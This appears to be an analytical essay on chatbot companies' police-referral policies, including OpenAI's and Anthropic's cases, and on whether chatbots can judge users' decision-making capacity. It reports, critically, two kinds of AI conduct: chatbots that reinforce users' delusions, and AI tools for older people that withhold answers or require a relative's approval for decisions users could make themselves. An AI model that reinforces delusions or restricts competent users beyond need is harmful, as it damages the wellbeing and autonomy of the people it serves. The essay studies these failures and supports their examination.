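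In a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the case. An automated system had flagged the user, and human reviewers considered both whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so they made no referral. The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed a second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary did not disclose when the user had opened it or what they had written there.

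O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account if it discovered that account today. The company had begun revising its criteria some months before the letter, with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The table compares OpenAI's descriptions of the threshold. The August 2025 wording comes from a blog post quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, and the April 2026 wording comes from OpenAI's statement on community safety.

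| Date | What reviewers had to find | What OpenAI would then do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" | Refer the user |
| August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Possibly refer the user ("may") |
| February 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even with no stated target, means or timing | Refer the user, including the account banned in June 2025 |
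| April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Notify the police |

Reviewers now look for a risk instead of a plan, so even an ambiguous question may matter. AM 920 The Answer's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2 Florida students used ChatGPT* cites court records alleging that a man asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body days before two students disappeared in April 2026. The question was ambiguous because it named no victim and crime novelists ask it too.

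O'Leary's claim that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police is puzzling, because the requirement of imminence has not changed. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers seem to have been right that no attack was about to happen, and a strict imminence test would have left the account unreported. If OpenAI would refer it now, either the company uses "imminent" to mean something closer to "serious", or it is judging the account with knowledge of the attack. O'Leary did not say how many other accounts banned in 2025 would also qualify, so outsiders cannot tell how far the threshold has moved.

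### The case for reporting sooner

The case usually cited for a duty to protect third parties is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

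The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The facts of the case complicate the use of that rule to argue that companies should report users sooner. The psychologist did go to the police, but this didn't save the woman in danger, whom nobody had warned. The majority also set a limit that closely resembles the least restrictive alternative principle. It said a therapist should reveal a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and even then should preserve as much of the patient's privacy as preventing the harm allows.

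The legal duty grew out of the relationship between therapist and patient, and a chatbot company has no such relationship with its users. The moral argument still applies fairly well, because the company may be the only party that knows about a threat, and potential victims cannot protect themselves from a threat they have not heard about.

Police may also have information that makes a vague message much more alarming. Canadian police said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. A reviewer who knew none of this might reasonably have taken the descriptions of gun violence for fantasy, when a local officer might not have. The best reason for a reporting threshold below certainty is that the company and the police may each hold only part of the evidence.

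The strongest example of a report that worked is the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, recounts the allegations from press reports and the arrest warrant. Zhou's girlfriend left him in March 2026, and did so by telephone because she feared his reaction in person. She tried to block him, but he kept contacting her from temporary numbers. He first discussed the relationship with ChatGPT, then described a plan to wait for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun, and to kill her and then himself if she refused to take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

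OpenAI sent an emergency disclosure to the FBI in May, and the FBI passed it to the sheriff's office. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages the woman had saved, and found details that only Zhou was likely to know. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawfully using a communication device. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two. Zhou must have a mental health evaluation, complete a programme for abusive partners, own no weapons and stay away from her.

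An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes the report as having "plausibly prevented harm". "Plausibly" is about right, because nobody can know whether Zhou would have carried out his plan. But the case for a referral did not depend on the chats alone, since he was already stalking a real person, who had kept the evidence. The milder options look inadequate because suggesting a helpline would not have protected her and banning him would have left his plan intact. OpenAI might not have known how to reach her, but the police could find her. So a police referral could well have been the least restrictive step that met the effectiveness threshold.

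### What monitoring costs everyone else

To find a user like Zhou, OpenAI has to check the conversations of people who have done nothing to arouse suspicion. The principle normally requires a real risk before anyone restricts a person, but scanning starts before there is any evidence about them. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with – and has a connection to authorities* says its reporters asked OpenAI in 2025 whether it scanned every chat, including those of paying users who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and had received no answer by publication.

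An automated check that picks conversations for people to read affects every user, because even those who are never flagged have to write knowing that someone might read their messages. The loss to each user is small, and more than a billion users bear it. OpenAI could reply that its model already has to process every message to answer it, so the check reveals nothing to anyone new. That reply is reasonable as far as the software goes, but users mostly care about which people might read what they write.

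Whether the loss of privacy is proportionate depends on how much protection the monitoring provides. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If the reviewers reach urgent cases too late, users give up privacy for less safety than they might expect. Hiring more reviewers would fix the delay but expose more conversations to strangers.

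Al-Sibai collected public reactions when OpenAI disclosed its reporting policy in August 2025, many of them from people who expected the monitoring to spread. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, pointed to Edward Snowden's revelations that technology companies had cooperated with American surveillance. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers, who often have to write about crimes and need their work to stay confidential. Ari Cohn, of the free speech group FIRE, put some of the responsibility on OpenAI's critics, because he considered reporting users the predictable result of suing the company and campaigning against it over what unwell users had done. If he is right, some of the monitoring may exist to protect OpenAI more than anyone at risk.

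Police contact can also harm the person reported. Several of Al-Sibai's commenters objected that armed officers, who often have little training in calming people down, can make a mental health crisis worse. Earlier in 2025, police had killed a man whose crisis involved delusions about a chatbot. The Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, a disability rights organisation named after the judge in Catherine Lake's case, has long argued that health workers and trained peers should respond to such crises instead of the police. Its argument concerns emergency services generally, but a company that phones the police relies on those services. Al-Sibai also raised the danger of swatting, in which someone uses a false report to send armed police to a victim's home. An attacker could do this by posing as the victim and typing threats into a chatbot.

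People who need help may also stay silent if they fear being reported, including some who might be talked out of violence. Huxiu makes this objection about Zhou's case, and Justice William Clark made it in his *Tarasoff* dissent. He argued that if therapists had to break confidences, patients would avoid treatment or hold back during it, and that more violence could result. The strength of the objection depends on evidence about how many people actually stay silent. If Clark's prediction is right, lowering the threshold for reporting could produce more referrals but make potential victims less safe.

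Defenders of reporting can answer that people still see therapists, even though therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. OpenAI, however, announced its policy in the middle of a long blog post, soon after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for chats with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist or a lawyer. A plain notice inside ChatGPT would be fairer, but it might also deter more people from speaking and so make the monitoring less useful. OpenAI still owes users the notice, because they cannot decide sensibly whom to confide in if they do not know who may be told.

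### Self-harm and threats to others

In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer threats against others to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, because people's exchanges with ChatGPT are unusually private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* contrasts this with a human therapist's duty to report a client in danger, although the details vary between American states.

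A suicidal user is both the person at risk and the person whose freedom the company would restrict. This explains the difference better than privacy alone, since someone who confesses violent thoughts is also sharing something very private. The suicidal user can accept help, refuse it or choose who else should know, while a potential murder victim has none of those choices unless someone tells them about the threat. A police visit is also a poor way to help someone who has threatened nobody, and there are more things to try with a suicidal user, who may want to live and may respond to a conversation.

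These are reasons to make police referrals for self-harm much rarer, but they are weaker reasons to rule them out entirely. If a user has taken an overdose and will not call an ambulance, messaging a friend who is asleep will not meet the effectiveness threshold, whereas an emergency call might.

OpenAI still seems to treat self-harm and harm to others differently when the user is an adult. Its April 2026 statement mentions police only for harm to others, and Huxiu was still describing the two policies in August. In May 2026, OpenAI added a milder step for self-harm, a message to a trusted contact. It has gone further for minors. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

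A single user can fall into both categories. Zhou allegedly planned to kill himself after killing his former girlfriend, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker died too. A reviewer who sees only the suicidal part may apply the more private policy and leave another person in danger. The reverse mistake is to send police to someone whose violent language expressed their own despair. In an unclear case, ChatGPT could ask whether the user is thinking of hurting anyone else.

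### How many users the companies report

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that in the announcement the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many led to arrests. It also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give a total for any earlier quarter.

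OpenAI has a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is about one for every five million users. That rate cannot show whether OpenAI is being careful or is missing most of the danger. A useful report would state how many cases the reviewers examined, how many referrals the police closed without finding a threat, and how many attacks were carried out by people whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

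OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. As a rough comparison, the company reported users on its own initiative more often in three months than governments asked it for content in the previous six. Over the same half-year it also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, as US law requires. Referrals over violence depend much more on the company's judgement about what a person meant, so OpenAI has more to explain about how it makes them.

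OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who, over two months, allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

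That objection matters whether or not the accusation is true. A violent sentence may answer a question, be part of a story or agree with something the model suggested, and an investigator needs both sides of the exchange to tell which. Sending fewer messages protects the user's privacy, but a selection that makes the user look more dangerous than they are is not the less restrictive option. If OpenAI gives the police a user's messages, it should include enough of the model's replies to make sense of them.

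The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

Even less is known about Anthropic. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on press accounts of two referrals. On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According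 to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither a threshold for reporting users nor an account of who decides. Brinsa doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet, which would be hard to defend. The delay in San Francisco shows why the lack of a published standard is a problem. If the danger was imminent, a report on Tuesday was very late, and if it was not, Anthropic had several days to find out more, though nothing public shows whether it tried. Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own chief executive. It had every right to protect him, but a published standard would make it easier to check that a stranger receives the same protection.

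### The June 2025 decision, step by step

OpenAI's reviewers appear to have faced a choice between only banning the user and also reporting them to the police. The least restrictive alternative principle requires a longer list of options. Some of the steps below existed in June 2025, some OpenAI built later for other purposes, and some still don't exist.

| Step | Could OpenAI have taken it in June 2025? | How it might have helped |
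|---|---|---|
| Keep the account open with stricter replies | Yes | Keeps the user talking and lets staff notice a change |
| Pause the account but leave support available | Only by building it first | Interrupts the fixation without cutting off help |
| Notify a parent or chosen contact | No such feature existed | Tells someone who can look at the user's real circumstances |
| Ask an expert in violence to assess the case | Yes, by consulting one | Gives a better reading of unclear messages |
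| Ban the user, then watch for a new account | Yes, but its system missed the account | Gives staff a second chance to assess the risk |
| Reopen the case when the criteria change | Yes, once they had changed | Catches users whom the old threshold excluded |
| Give the police limited information and ask for a check | Probably, through general channels | Combines the chats with what local officers know |

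Stricter replies would have addressed any harm that ChatGPT itself was doing. In a California lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff claims that the chatbot worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. The plaintiff wants a court to stop it from providing therapy or writing diagnostic analyses of identifiable people. If a chatbot is reinforcing a user's fixation, changing its replies is the mildest and most direct step. But O'Leary's letter does not show whether that happened in Tumbler Ridge, and stricter replies could not have removed a gun from a house.

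OpenAI has since built a pause of the kind in the table, but for users who look for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now interrupts these users, explains the consequences and points them to help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A version for violent fixation could have kept the Tumbler Ridge user in touch with someone trained to help, though no one can know whether the user would have accepted that help.

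Notifying a family member would have been risky. The notice might have reached someone able to secure the guns, but it could also have provoked the user, and the attacker's mother was among the dead. OpenAI had no way to judge which outcome was more likely.

The remaining options required better judgement more than new technology. An outside expert could have told the reviewers how seriously to take the messages, and the only further loss of privacy would have been one more person reading them. When OpenAI began loosening its criteria, it could have reviewed its recent bans for violence, though O'Leary mentions no such review. If the new criteria were in use before February 2026, that review could have led OpenAI to report the account to the police in time for them to act.

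A limited approach to the police is the hardest option to assess. OpenAI could have summarised the concern, asked whether local officers knew of any reason to take it seriously, and offered the conversation if they did. That would have disclosed less than a full referral. But a company can't control what officers do once they have a name, and in June 2025 OpenAI had no direct contact in the Canadian police. It promised to arrange one only after the attack. The police already knew about the household, so a tip might have led them to look again at the guns, or just to make another visit like the earlier ones.

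Given what the reviewers could have known, declining to make a full report in June 2025 was defensible if the messages contained no plan. Taking no further action after the ban was much harder to defend. A ban removes the user's access and the company's best means of observing the user, but it doesn't remove a weapon. Because no attack was imminent, OpenAI had eight months to consult someone, review the case again or ask the police a question. Under its imminence test, reviewers knew when to call the police at once, but had no steps to follow for a serious danger that might take months to develop.

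## Whether a chatbot can assess a user's capacity to decide

When only the user is in danger, a soft paternalist may override the user's choice only if it was uninformed, involuntary or not competent. Clinicians and courts examine some of these conditions when they assess capacity. They usually have the person in front of them, and often medical records and a relative to ask. A chatbot has what the user types and perhaps some memory of earlier chats.

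### How clinicians and courts define capacity

A person's capacity can vary with the decision and the time, according to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind. A woman with dementia may be able to choose who helps her wash but not whether to sell her house. A man too drunk to make a serious decision at midnight may be able to make it the next morning. A diagnosis doesn't establish that someone lacks capacity either. According to *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, estimates of how many people lack capacity range from about 2.8% of healthy older people to 68% of patients with learning disabilities, which leaves almost a third of the latter group able to decide for themselves.

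In England and Wales, the law presumes that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and an unwise decision is not in itself evidence of incapacity. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information
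- retain it
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means

The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a "functional" test because it looks at the process of deciding rather than the result. Under section 2 of the Act, the inability must also come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The disturbance can be temporary, and Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the effects of drugs and alcohol among the possible causes. But section 2 also forbids inferring incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A chatbot would make that mistake if it treated strange spelling at 3 a.m. as proof of incapacity.

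American clinicians mostly assess capacity by four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical case that shows how these abilities differ. David is 79 and has had a heart attack before. He has had chest pain for half an hour, much like earlier episodes that put him in hospital. His wife calls an ambulance, and he refuses to go. He is in distress but knows who and where he is and what day it is.

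Those facts do not show whether David has capacity. The paramedics need to know whether he can explain that he may be having another heart attack and what a hospital could do about it (understanding). He must also be able to accept that this applies to him (appreciation), compare going with staying in light of what he cares about (reasoning), and state a decision that does not change from minute to minute (expressing a choice). The 2005 Act does not list appreciation separately, but someone who cannot believe a fact about their own illness will usually be unable to use or weigh it.

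Refusing to answer the paramedics' questions would also not settle whether the user has capacity. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) warns clinicians not to treat disagreement with medical advice, or unwillingness to be assessed, as a lack of capacity.

### Scoring the four abilities

The best-known structured interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, which Grisso and Appelbaum developed in the 1990s. The clinician tells the patient about the disorder and the proposed treatment, asks the patient to restate the information in their own words, and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2.

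| Ability | What the clinician scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The patient's account of the disorder, the treatment, and its risks and benefits | 6 |
| Appreciation | Whether the patient accepts having the disorder and that treatment might help | 4 |
| Reasoning | Whether the patient considers consequences, compares options and chooses consistently with the reasons given | 8 |
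| Expressing a choice | Whether the patient states a clear choice | 2 |

The scores do not add up to a total, and no cut-off separates people with capacity from those without it. A patient with full marks for understanding can still lack capacity because of a delusion about the treatment, so the clinician has to make the final judgement. The interview alone takes about half an hour, according to *Capacity & Competency Evaluation*, a guide from BastionGPT, which sells AI software to clinicians.

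Trained assessors agree well when they use the MacCAT-T. Cairns and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers see the same psychiatric inpatients in London on separate days, combining the MacCAT-T with a clinical interview. Their yes-or-no judgements of capacity agreed with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two assessors can still agree and both be wrong. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for checking a single assessment, and that physicians' own values influence the results. This also limits what a test of a chatbot can prove, because the chatbot's answers can only be compared with clinicians' opinions.

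### Whether the standard should rise with the stakes

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the riskier a choice is, the more decision-making ability a patient should need to make it. They saw any standard as a compromise between overriding someone who can decide and abandoning someone who can't. As the possible harm grows, the second error becomes more serious, so the standard should rise. If David understands the main facts but has hardly thought about them, he might therefore have the capacity to accept the ambulance but not to refuse it. Feinberg's standard for voluntariness also rises with the stakes.

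Mark Wicclair objected in the journal *Bioethics* in 1991 that the risk of a choice doesn't determine how hard it is to understand. If the standard for capacity rises with the danger, a doctor who dislikes a refusal can keep raising it until the patient fails, and so present paternalism as a finding that the patient lacks capacity. It is also odd that David could be judged able to accept medical advice but not to refuse it, because he has to weigh the same facts either way. Defenders of the sliding scale can reply that when he agrees with the advice, less depends on his own reasoning.

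A middle position keeps the required ability fixed but calls for stronger evidence of it when the stakes are high. That seems the better rule for a chatbot. It gives the model a reason to ask another question when death is possible, which is a small burden on the user, without letting it judge users incapable because of what they have chosen. MacIntyre and colleagues assume a sliding scale and expect AI to apply a changing threshold more accurately than people do. A program might well apply it more consistently, but someone still has to decide how steeply the threshold should rise with the stakes.

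### The objection from disability rights

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and make decisions that have legal force. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not take legal capacity away because of a real or supposed deficit in mental capacity.

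The committee rejected functional tests like the one in the 2005 Act because states apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because the tests rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of a human mind. The committee wanted states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which people get help to understand and communicate but make the final decision themselves. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests.

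Critics reply that support sometimes fails. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2018 that abolishing competence tests would harm people with mental disabilities, and proposed combining the tests with support. The psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out that will and preferences can conflict. A man with delirium may want to live and still pull out the drip keeping him alive. Someone then has to decide whether to follow his will or his preference, and that decision is hard to distinguish from an assessment of capacity.

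These replies are persuasive for the extreme cases. But the committee's doubt about reading minds is still a strong objection to a chatbot assessing capacity, because a chatbot has less information than any doctor. The committee's positive proposal suits a chatbot well, because language models can already explain things patiently and help people put decisions into words.

### What a chatbot can learn about each ability

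Understanding is the easiest ability to check in writing. MacIntyre and colleagues cite evidence that failed communication is one of the most common reasons doctors find patients incapable, and a chatbot can rephrase an explanation repeatedly, or in another language, without getting impatient. But because the explanation stays on the screen, a user can copy it back without having taken it in, so the chatbot gets almost no evidence of whether the user can retain it.

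Appreciation is much harder to assess, because the assessor has to know what is true. A user who writes that a former partner is tracking her phone may be deluded or may be in danger. A psychiatrist could ask her sister, but a chatbot can ask only the user. People who lack insight into their illness may never mention their health, and may just ask for help planning a business that will end poverty by the spring.

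A chatbot can assess only the reasoning that a user writes down, and some of that reasoning may have come from the chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A statistical model in which the chatbot's delusional messages influenced the user's later ones fitted the data much better than a model without that influence. The chatbots' delusional messages also had a lasting effect on their own later messages. The sample is small and the method cannot prove causation. Still, a chatbot that has been agreeing with a user for hours is poorly placed to assess their judgement.

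Users normally express a choice clearly because they type it. But the chatbot cannot detect whether someone else is holding the phone or dictating the answers, and one message does not show that a choice is stable.

Intoxication can affect all four abilities, and a chatbot has few ways to detect that a user has been drinking. It cannot smell alcohol or see whether the person is unsteady. Typing errors are weak evidence because autocorrect may remove them, and because they can also come from dyslexia, writing in a second language or typing on a moving bus. The chatbot can ask about drinking, but it cannot verify the answer.

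Role-play causes the opposite problem, since a user may write convincingly as someone who is losing their mind. Mehta and colleagues told raters not to mark jokes, stories or hypothetical statements as delusional. Three human raters who could see the preceding messages still agreed only moderately on how to classify what users had written (a kappa of 0.53).

Memory across chats would help with some of this. A sudden change in how someone writes is more informative than anything in a single message, and a psychiatrist would want to know about it. But memory requires the company to keep more of what users say, and several people may share one account. Memory also can't supply a diagnosis that no one has made yet. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate share of people who develop psychosis in connection with chatbots are having their first episode.

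### How well language models have done in tests

No published study appears to have tested a chatbot's judgement of a live user's capacity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using 234 cases that Turkish civil courts had sent to a hospital. A board of three specialists had assessed each person and recommended full guardianship, a more limited measure or no measure. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read an anonymised summary of each case and the relevant law, then chose from the same options.

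Gemini did best, matching the board in 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched it in 65.8%, which makes Gemini's result less impressive. All three models did well when the board chose full guardianship or none. Accuracy dropped to about 30% in the 27 cases where the board chose Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which lets people request guardianship because of old age, disability or serious illness. In these cases, the most common mistake was recommending full guardianship under a different article.

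The models' errors were partly excusable because Article 408 depends on the person's own request, and the summaries did not mention whether anyone had made one. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnosis and too little to the abilities people still had. The models erred towards the most restrictive measure on the list, but this was rarely apparent from their written explanations. A safety check for recommendations of full guardianship that lacked clear grounds or neglected milder options flagged only 4 of 702 outputs.

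These results came from summaries that specialists prepared, which included findings from forensic, neurological and psychiatric examinations. Chatbot users provide nothing like this, so a chatbot assessing them would probably do worse than 86.3%.

Two other studies compared models with clinicians. Mugu and colleagues gave three older models 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, including David's and five others on capacity to consent. ChatGPT agreed with the majority of a panel of five doctors in 27 cases. It agreed in 39 after the researchers refined the prompts, but they refined them on the same 44 cases, so it is unknown how well the new prompts would work on other cases. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 35 physicians and psychologists.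 In both groups, ratings of how well patients functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about who should get support. The models also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were, so a chatbot's statement that it could be wrong is not evidence that it made a careful assessment.

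More research exists on whether models can recognise the states that often impair capacity. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 fictional cases written with the help of a language model. There were sixteen cases each of psychosis, severe mood episodes such as mania, and intoxication, withdrawal or other effects of drugs and alcohol. The chatbots had to choose how soon each person needed an assessment, and they underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). In those trials they often identified that the person had deteriorated badly or could no longer protect themselves, but chose a slower response because there was no suicidal intent or violence. This is worrying because people can lose the capacity to decide without being suicidal or violent.

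Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time, though clinicians also disagreed more about cases of intermediate urgency. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels of urgency. This supports the point about sliding scales, that choosing a threshold is separate from being able to tell cases apart. The chatbots' stated confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy, since they reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

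Each chatbot in that study received one long message containing every relevant fact and didn't have to ask follow-up questions, whereas real users leave things out. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, used prompts closer to ordinary messages and had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies without knowing which version had produced them. The study tested three versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-5, on 79 psychotic prompts, according to NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports the researchers' conclusion that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies too often to be acceptable in clinical care. A model that replied badly may still have recognized the psychosis, but if so, that recognition did not help the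 user.

Judging real conversations is even harder. In Mehta and colleagues' study, automated labeling identified 80% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, but about a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The logs came from people who had experienced delusions. Ordinary users send far fewer delusional messages, so the share of false alarms would probably be much higher for them.

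Newer models have come out since these tests and may well reason better about a written case, but better reasoning would not reveal whether a user is drunk or whether the former partner is really tracking the phone. Progress has not been steady either. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same companies and found only small, inconsistent changes in how many emergencies the models caught.

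### When a system assumes that users need protection

Some AI tools for older people already build in assumptions about what their users can decide. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used such tools, including medical question services and companion chatbots. They interviewed 31 of them, all with mild or moderate impairment. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or family member instead.

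The tools often withheld definite answers or brought in a relative. When one 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required face recognition from a second person. Another man, told to consult his family about things he felt able to decide, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A third wanted only a general idea about a health question but kept being told to see a doctor. Almost everyone with mild impairment described such tensions. Some also valued the limits. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry, but that limited information now suited him.

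Complaints almost disappeared in the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as success. Because these people used the tools less, expected less of them, and had many of their choices made by relatives, they may have been less able to notice or object to a restriction. A carer's remark that one woman "just does whatever she's told" is not evidence that she agreed.

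The study recruited participants from selected clinics and hospitals and measured no outcomes, so it cannot show how many accidents the restrictions prevented. It does show why a single setting for everyone with a diagnosis is a poor substitute for asking about the particular decision. The tools also had an advantage over a general chatbot, because doctors had already assessed their users. Meng and colleagues suggest that a system could adjust its protection by watching for slow replies, confusion or frustration. Nobody has shown that these signs reflect a user's capacity to decide, and frustration may mean only that the protection is too strict.

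Some of the app's features helped people decide for themselves. When one man could not find his medicine, a question from the app about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before gradually helped him remember. The 2005 Act requires this sort of help before anyone may conclude that a person lacks capacity. Such help has limits, since another participant found the constant questions suffocating when he was tired.

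### Age as a substitute for capacity

Companies do not assess each user's capacity. The closest they come on a large scale is estimating age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's system estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner has given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses, and says that the system "is not perfect".

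OpenAI has not published a full set of error rates for its age-detection system. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, but gives no rate. Conversation may be a better guide to age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on five popular chatbots, which estimated age with 93–99% accuracy. KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), from a research institute at Georgetown University, judges methods by their accuracy and also by how easily people evade them, how much privacy users lose, and whether eligible users can still get in.

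Even a perfect estimate of age would not measure capacity. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), an English case about contraceptive advice for girls under 16, the House of Lords held that a child under that age can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Under this test, a thoughtful fifteen-year-old may be able to make one decision but not another. OpenAI's system applies the same restrictions to her as to every other teenager, and applies none of them to a delirious man of fifty.

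The 2005 Act presumes capacity, whereas OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. OpenAI can reasonably defend this default because age limits are predictable and easy to apply, states use them for alcohol and driving, and assessing each teenager would require far more prying. Those reasons justify a default setting on violent role-play, but they would be poor grounds for refusing a direct answer to a seventeen-year-old who has clearly understood a question about her own treatment.

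### Asking without accusing

A chatbot can still ask the questions a good clinician would ask, as long as they come across as help. In a hypothetical case, a woman writes at three in the morning that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder and is stopping tonight because she has been chosen and needs a clear head. "Chosen" could reflect a grandiose delusion, or it could mean that a gallery has picked her for a residency.

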